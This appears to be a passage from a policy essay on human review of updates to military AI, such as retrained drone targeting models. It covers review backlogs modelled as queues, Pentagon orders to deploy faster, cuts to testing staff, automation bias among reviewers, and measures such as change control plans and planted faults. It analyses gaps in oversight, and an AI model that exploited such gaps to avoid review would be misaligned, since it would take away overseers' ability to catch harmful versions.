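The manufacturer might be sued in civil court. American suppliers can often avoid liability for a design that the government approved if the equipment matched the approved specifications and they disclosed the dangers they knew about. A firm that changed the model after approval could lose that protection. Blycha and colleagues add that unpredictability is a weak excuse in civil law, because a person can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm without having foreseen the exact event. Engineers know that retraining can make a model forget, so they would find it hard to argue that the new mistakes with hay wagons were unforeseeable. However, courts are often reluctant to apply ordinary negligence law to combat decisions.

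Defenders of the present rules reply that commanders already have the necessary duties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as the most common view in defence policy, where people tend to see AI weapons as an extension of older automated ones. A commander must take precautions whatever software a drone carries. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, certification and training, so sending an untested version over a village would already break the rules.

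This view has a practical advantage, because requiring a full review after every retraining would also delay an update that stopped drones from attacking wagons. A commander can act sooner by keeping an unfamiliar version away from farmland, having an operator confirm each target, or going back to the old version.

But a commander can do this only if somebody explains what has changed. Just Security describes a similar difficulty with a drone swarm sent to attack a particular group of tanks. If the tanks scatter and the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike. In the hay wagon case, the commander may have approved drones that behaved very differently from the ones that flew.

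Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to review their training periodically so that commanders understand a weapon's limits, but periodic reviews may not keep up with weekly updates. A force that sends a note with each update should also state in it whether anyone has reviewed that version.

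## When updates arrive faster than people can review them

A force that retrains its models every week needs people to review the new versions just as often. If versions arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the force must either hold some back or deploy some without proper review. Delays can become very long even when reviewers can keep up on average.

### A simple queue

Suppose a review team can clear μ updates a week on average, and λ updates arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the mean time from an update's arrival to its clearance, in weeks, is

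W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

If the team can clear four updates a week and three arrive, the mean time from arrival to clearance is 1 ÷ (4 − 3), or one week. At 3.8 arrivals a week, it is five weeks. If five arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit.

| Updates arriving per week | Share of the team's time in use | Mean time to clearance | Updates waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | half a week | 1 |
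| 3 | 75% | 1 week | 3 |
| 3.5 | 88% | 2 weeks | 7 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 weeks | 19 |
| 5 | 100% | keeps growing | about 1 more each week |

The review itself takes a quarter of a week on average, or 1.75 days. At 3.8 arrivals a week, an update therefore spends nearly all of its five weeks waiting for the team to start. Waits build up when several updates arrive together or one review takes unusually long, because a team that is busy 95 per cent of the time has little spare time to catch up. About one update in 20 would take more than 15 weeks.

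When a review team is busy, small changes in staffing can have a large effect on how long updates take to get through review. If 3.8 updates arrive a week, raising the team's capacity from four reviews a week to five cuts the mean time from five weeks to six days. Lowering capacity from 4 to 3.9 doubles the mean time to ten weeks.

The formula assumes that updates arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that one team handles the updates in order of arrival. It also assumes that the rates of arrival and review stay the same long enough for the wait to settle around an average. Real offices differ from this, and if every review took exactly 1.75 days, the five weeks would fall to about 2.6. In war the wait could also be longer than the formula predicts, because one new enemy net may lead many brigades to ask for updates in the same week.

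The least realistic assumption is that every update stays in the queue until somebody reviews it. When engineers retrain a drone model, the new version usually replaces the one waiting for review, so the team can drop the old one. The backlog for a single model then stays small, and the force skips some versions. The formula better describes an office that reviews many different systems.

### What a force can do about a backlog

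A force can hold each update until people have reviewed it. This keeps the standard of review, but the lessons in the update get older during the wait. In the earlier example of a net that lasts 90 days, a five-week queue would cut the useful life of a six-day update from 84 days to 49.

The team can also review each update less thoroughly. With five updates arriving a week, it would need to cut its average review from 1.75 days to about 1.2 to get the mean time back to one week. It would probably take that half day from the open-ended part of the work, when an experienced reviewer looks for faults that no test covers. A busy team can start doing this without anyone deciding to.

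Reviewing only some updates leaves more time for each of them. If two of the five are exempt from human review, the other three again get an average of one week each. The approach depends on choosing the right two to exempt.

Finally, the force can use software to check each update. A program can run thousands of stored images through every new version in minutes, so it rarely has a backlog. But it finds only the kinds of fault it was written to detect. OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. A second AI model could search more widely, though it may miss the same faults if it was trained on the same footage. If no person can stop the update after these checks, the force has moved to automatic release.

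### American orders to move faster

The United States has published more about this problem than any other country, mostly in instructions to officials to speed up. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) wrote in its AI strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Pentagon manuals and directives, not statutes, require much of the testing needed for a careful release, so the board could in principle waive it.

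Under the strategy's best-known deadline, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange for the latest models from AI vendors to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. This rule covers new commercial models, such as the language models behind planning tools, but not the retraining of a drone's recognition model on combat data. The strategy also calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", but sets no number of days for this.

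Militaries also use commercial models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May the Pentagon increased the number of vendors approved to provide such models on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every two months, evaluators would have to examine almost one a week.

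Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers, but they criticize it for doing so without building up the staff and facilities to evaluate what came through. They also report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deployment deadline to it, but the text the White House published contains no such deadline. It gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and to update their buying procedures so they can adopt new models quickly. It also directs them to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so someone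 in government has to examine suppliers' updates too.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful stance than the administration took at first. The text partly supports both readings. The memorandum's effect on reviewers will depend on whether their number grows with the number of models.

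### Fewer people to check the results

So far the number of people who check new weapons has mostly fallen. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number later rose to 45.

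*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines the effects of the cut. A table in the report lists only 89 posts beforehand, perhaps because it leaves out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which dealt with emerging technologies. The testing office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Even so, the number of programmes per post rose from two or three, depending on which starting figure for posts is right, to almost four.

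GAO found that the testing office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which is unfortunate because its software has to change often. The auditors identified a higher risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The testing office oversees the testing of selected weapons and doesn't approve every software change, so the cuts are evidence about the general capacity for independent checking but don't show how many updates went unreviewed.

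A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covered Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online summary of the audit, adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

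The Pentagon had 378 known uses of AI that February. The armed services and agencies do most of the checking themselves, while the office writes guidance and tools. A staff shortage at the office still makes their work harder. For example, if nobody there produces a shared test for catastrophic forgetting, each service has to write its own or go without.

### When AI writes the update

AI can also write the code around a model, which speeds up changes that engineers used to make by hand. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds the developers accountable for it. Developers must also keep a record of the models and important datasets they used.

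Under the same instruction, officials are also to speed up the process by automating testing as far as practical, testing continuously instead of only at the end, and delegating decisions to the lowest practical level. Speed is compatible with human review as long as automatic tests free reviewers to concentrate on the critical changes and AI doesn't produce those changes faster than people can read them.

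How the instruction applies to retraining is less clear. New weights are not code in the usual sense, and a training program that adjusts them may not count as an AI generating a change. A separate paragraph requires developers to verify the performance of any AI-enabled capability before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. That paragraph doesn't specify whether every retrained version counts as a new deployment.

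Human review of AI-written code can be demanding. A software manager at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said that his teams reject about 70 per cent of it before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The figure suggests that the reviewers examine the code closely, though it doesn't show how many faults remain in what they accept. The Pentagon warns on its software site, Code.mil, that generative AI turns engineers "from creators to reviewers". A force that uses AI to produce more code with the same engineers will therefore need them to spend more time on review.

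### Deference to machine advice

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a bad update because a program has already passed it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested for this bias in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

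Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

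Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The civilians paid little attention to the testing label. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, they followed wrong AI advice 9 per cent of the time. The paper's text and tables give different overall rates of switching, but in both the cadets switched far less often than the civilians.

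Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', and suggest that military education may help. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The civilian survey also took place three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

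The cadets' response to the label could be a problem for software review. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to the quality of the advice. Similarly, a retrained model may have passed many tests, none of which included hay wagons, and a reviewer who respects testing may check the model less closely because of those results.

A good track record can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If one update in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99 times out of 100 and may feel justified. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, likewise argue that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, and that pressure for speed tempts a force to skip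 continued checks. They did not test this experimentally, but their argument fits the situation of a reviewer with 19 updates waiting.

People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification from their ship's combat system before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A reviewer who blocks a sound update out of general suspicion leaves crews with a model that misses trucks. None of these studies tested people who review software, so nobody knows how often either mistake happens in that job.

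### Sorting updates by risk

The most direct remedy for a backlog is to hire more reviewers, and even one more helps a busy team a lot. But good reviewers are scarce, and a force has to train them first. GAO has separately recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, using digital copies of weapons. This should spread out the work, and testers who already know a system can review its next version faster.

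A force can also sort updates by risk. A new setting within an approved range might need only automatic checks, while a retrained model might need an engineer's review and a new type of target might need a full review with lawyers. As with legal review, the force should run the automatic tests before sorting and have a person review any version that does noticeably worse on civilian objects.

Sorting by urgency, by contrast, moves the delay without removing it. If one of the 3.8 weekly updates is urgent and the team stops other work to review it, urgent updates clear in about two days, but the others take 6.7 weeks instead of five. That may be worthwhile, unless commanders start marking every update urgent.

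### Approving changes in advance

American regulation of medical software offers a way to handle routine retraining. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. For AI software, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will retrain and test each version, and what risks the changes could bring. The manufacturer can then release versions that stay within the plan without going back to the FDA each time.

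A similar plan for the drone might let engineers retrain it to find army trucks under new nets, but not add pickup trucks as targets. It could also require every version to mistake no more than 4 per cent of the hay wagons in a hidden test set for vehicles, the old model's rate in the invented example. The version with a rate of 40 per cent would fail this test. Limits on model types and settings alone would have allowed it.

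A military update plan works only while its test images resemble what the system sees on the battlefield. Opponents will deliberately try to change what it sees, a problem the FDA doesn't face when hospitals' scanners and patients change. The plan should therefore expire after a few months, or sooner if incoming footage starts to look different from the test images. A team outside the manufacturer should hold the images and run the tests, since the manufacturer has an interest in passing.

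### Human sampling and fixed release dates

If automatic checks decide most releases, people can still examine a random sample in depth. This is a good way to find out whether the checks work, but it is unlikely to stop any particular bad update. If reviewers examine one update in five and never miss a fault in those they examine, an average of four dangerous versions will be released before they find one. It also takes many samples to show that faults are rare. By the rule of three, 60 sampled updates without a fault are still compatible with a fault rate of 5 per cent, and collecting that many takes more than a year at one a week.

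The force can test its reviewers by mixing versions with known faults into the real updates, much as airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers catch only three of ten planted faults, their approval means little, and the force should give them more time or better tools. Planted faults also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when nearly every real update is sound. The planted versions must never reach a drone.

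Fixed release dates reduce the backlog by making updates arrive at regular intervals. In the queue with 3.8 arrivals a week, even spacing would cut the mean time an update spends waiting and under review from five weeks to about 2.5, even if review times still varied. The gain is larger when all the updates are to one model, because engineers can retrain it several times a week but submit only the latest version once a week, so the team reviews one version instead of four.

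The drawback is that a correction finished on Friday waits almost a week. Combining several changes in one release also makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault, as OpenAI discovered. A force would need an emergency route for fixes that can't wait, but it should still try them with a few units first, a step CrowdStrike skipped.

### Whether delay costs more than error

Advocates of speed reply that a delayed update can kill people too. Hegseth made this case in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has also said that the Pentagon now treats barriers in testing and data sharing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The advocates are right that delaying an update doesn't free a reviewer from responsibility for deaths.

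How much delay a review is worth depends on several quantities. In an invented case, a sound update saves one soldier's life a day. One update in 20 is dangerous and would cost 50 lives before anybody withdrew it, and a review catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. On average, each review then prevents

0.05 × 0.80 × 50 = 2 deaths

Each day of delay leads to an average of 0.95 deaths, because 19 updates in 20 are sound. The review saves an average of two lives, so it is worth doing if it delays the update by less than 2 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1 days. A 1.75-day review is just within that limit, while a five-week queue would lead to about 33 deaths.

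In this example the review takes up only a small part of the five weeks, so the advocates' argument is a strong one against the queue but not against the review. Raising the team's capacity from four reviews a week to five would not be enough, because a six-day delay would still lose more than five lives to save two. The force would have to raise it to just over seven, or send people far fewer updates to review. If a sound update saved only one life every ten days, however, a delay of three weeks would be acceptable. If a trial with a few units would limit the harm from a bad version to five lives, the worthwhile delay falls to about five hours, though such a trial can't be relied on to reveal a rare fault.

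The calculation gives all deaths equal weight, which a commander is not permitted to do. Even if an unreviewed update would save more soldiers on average, the commander must still take precautions against harming civilians.

The advocates' best historical example also supports only part of their case. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software was already finished and on its way, so faster delivery would have helped, but a lighter review would not have shortened those ten days. The Pentagon's firmest deadline applies to commercial models, where the advocates' argument is usually weaker. A headquarters that plans with last month's language model for a few more weeks is in much less danger than an air-defence crew whose software can't track an incoming missile.

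Nobody has published the figures needed to settle the question for a real force. The January strategy requires monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon's priority projects deploy AI, along with measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. It doesn't require figures on how many releases had to be withdrawn or how long updates waited for review. A force could start by recording when each update arrived, when its review began, what the reviewers found, and which faults turned up later in the field.
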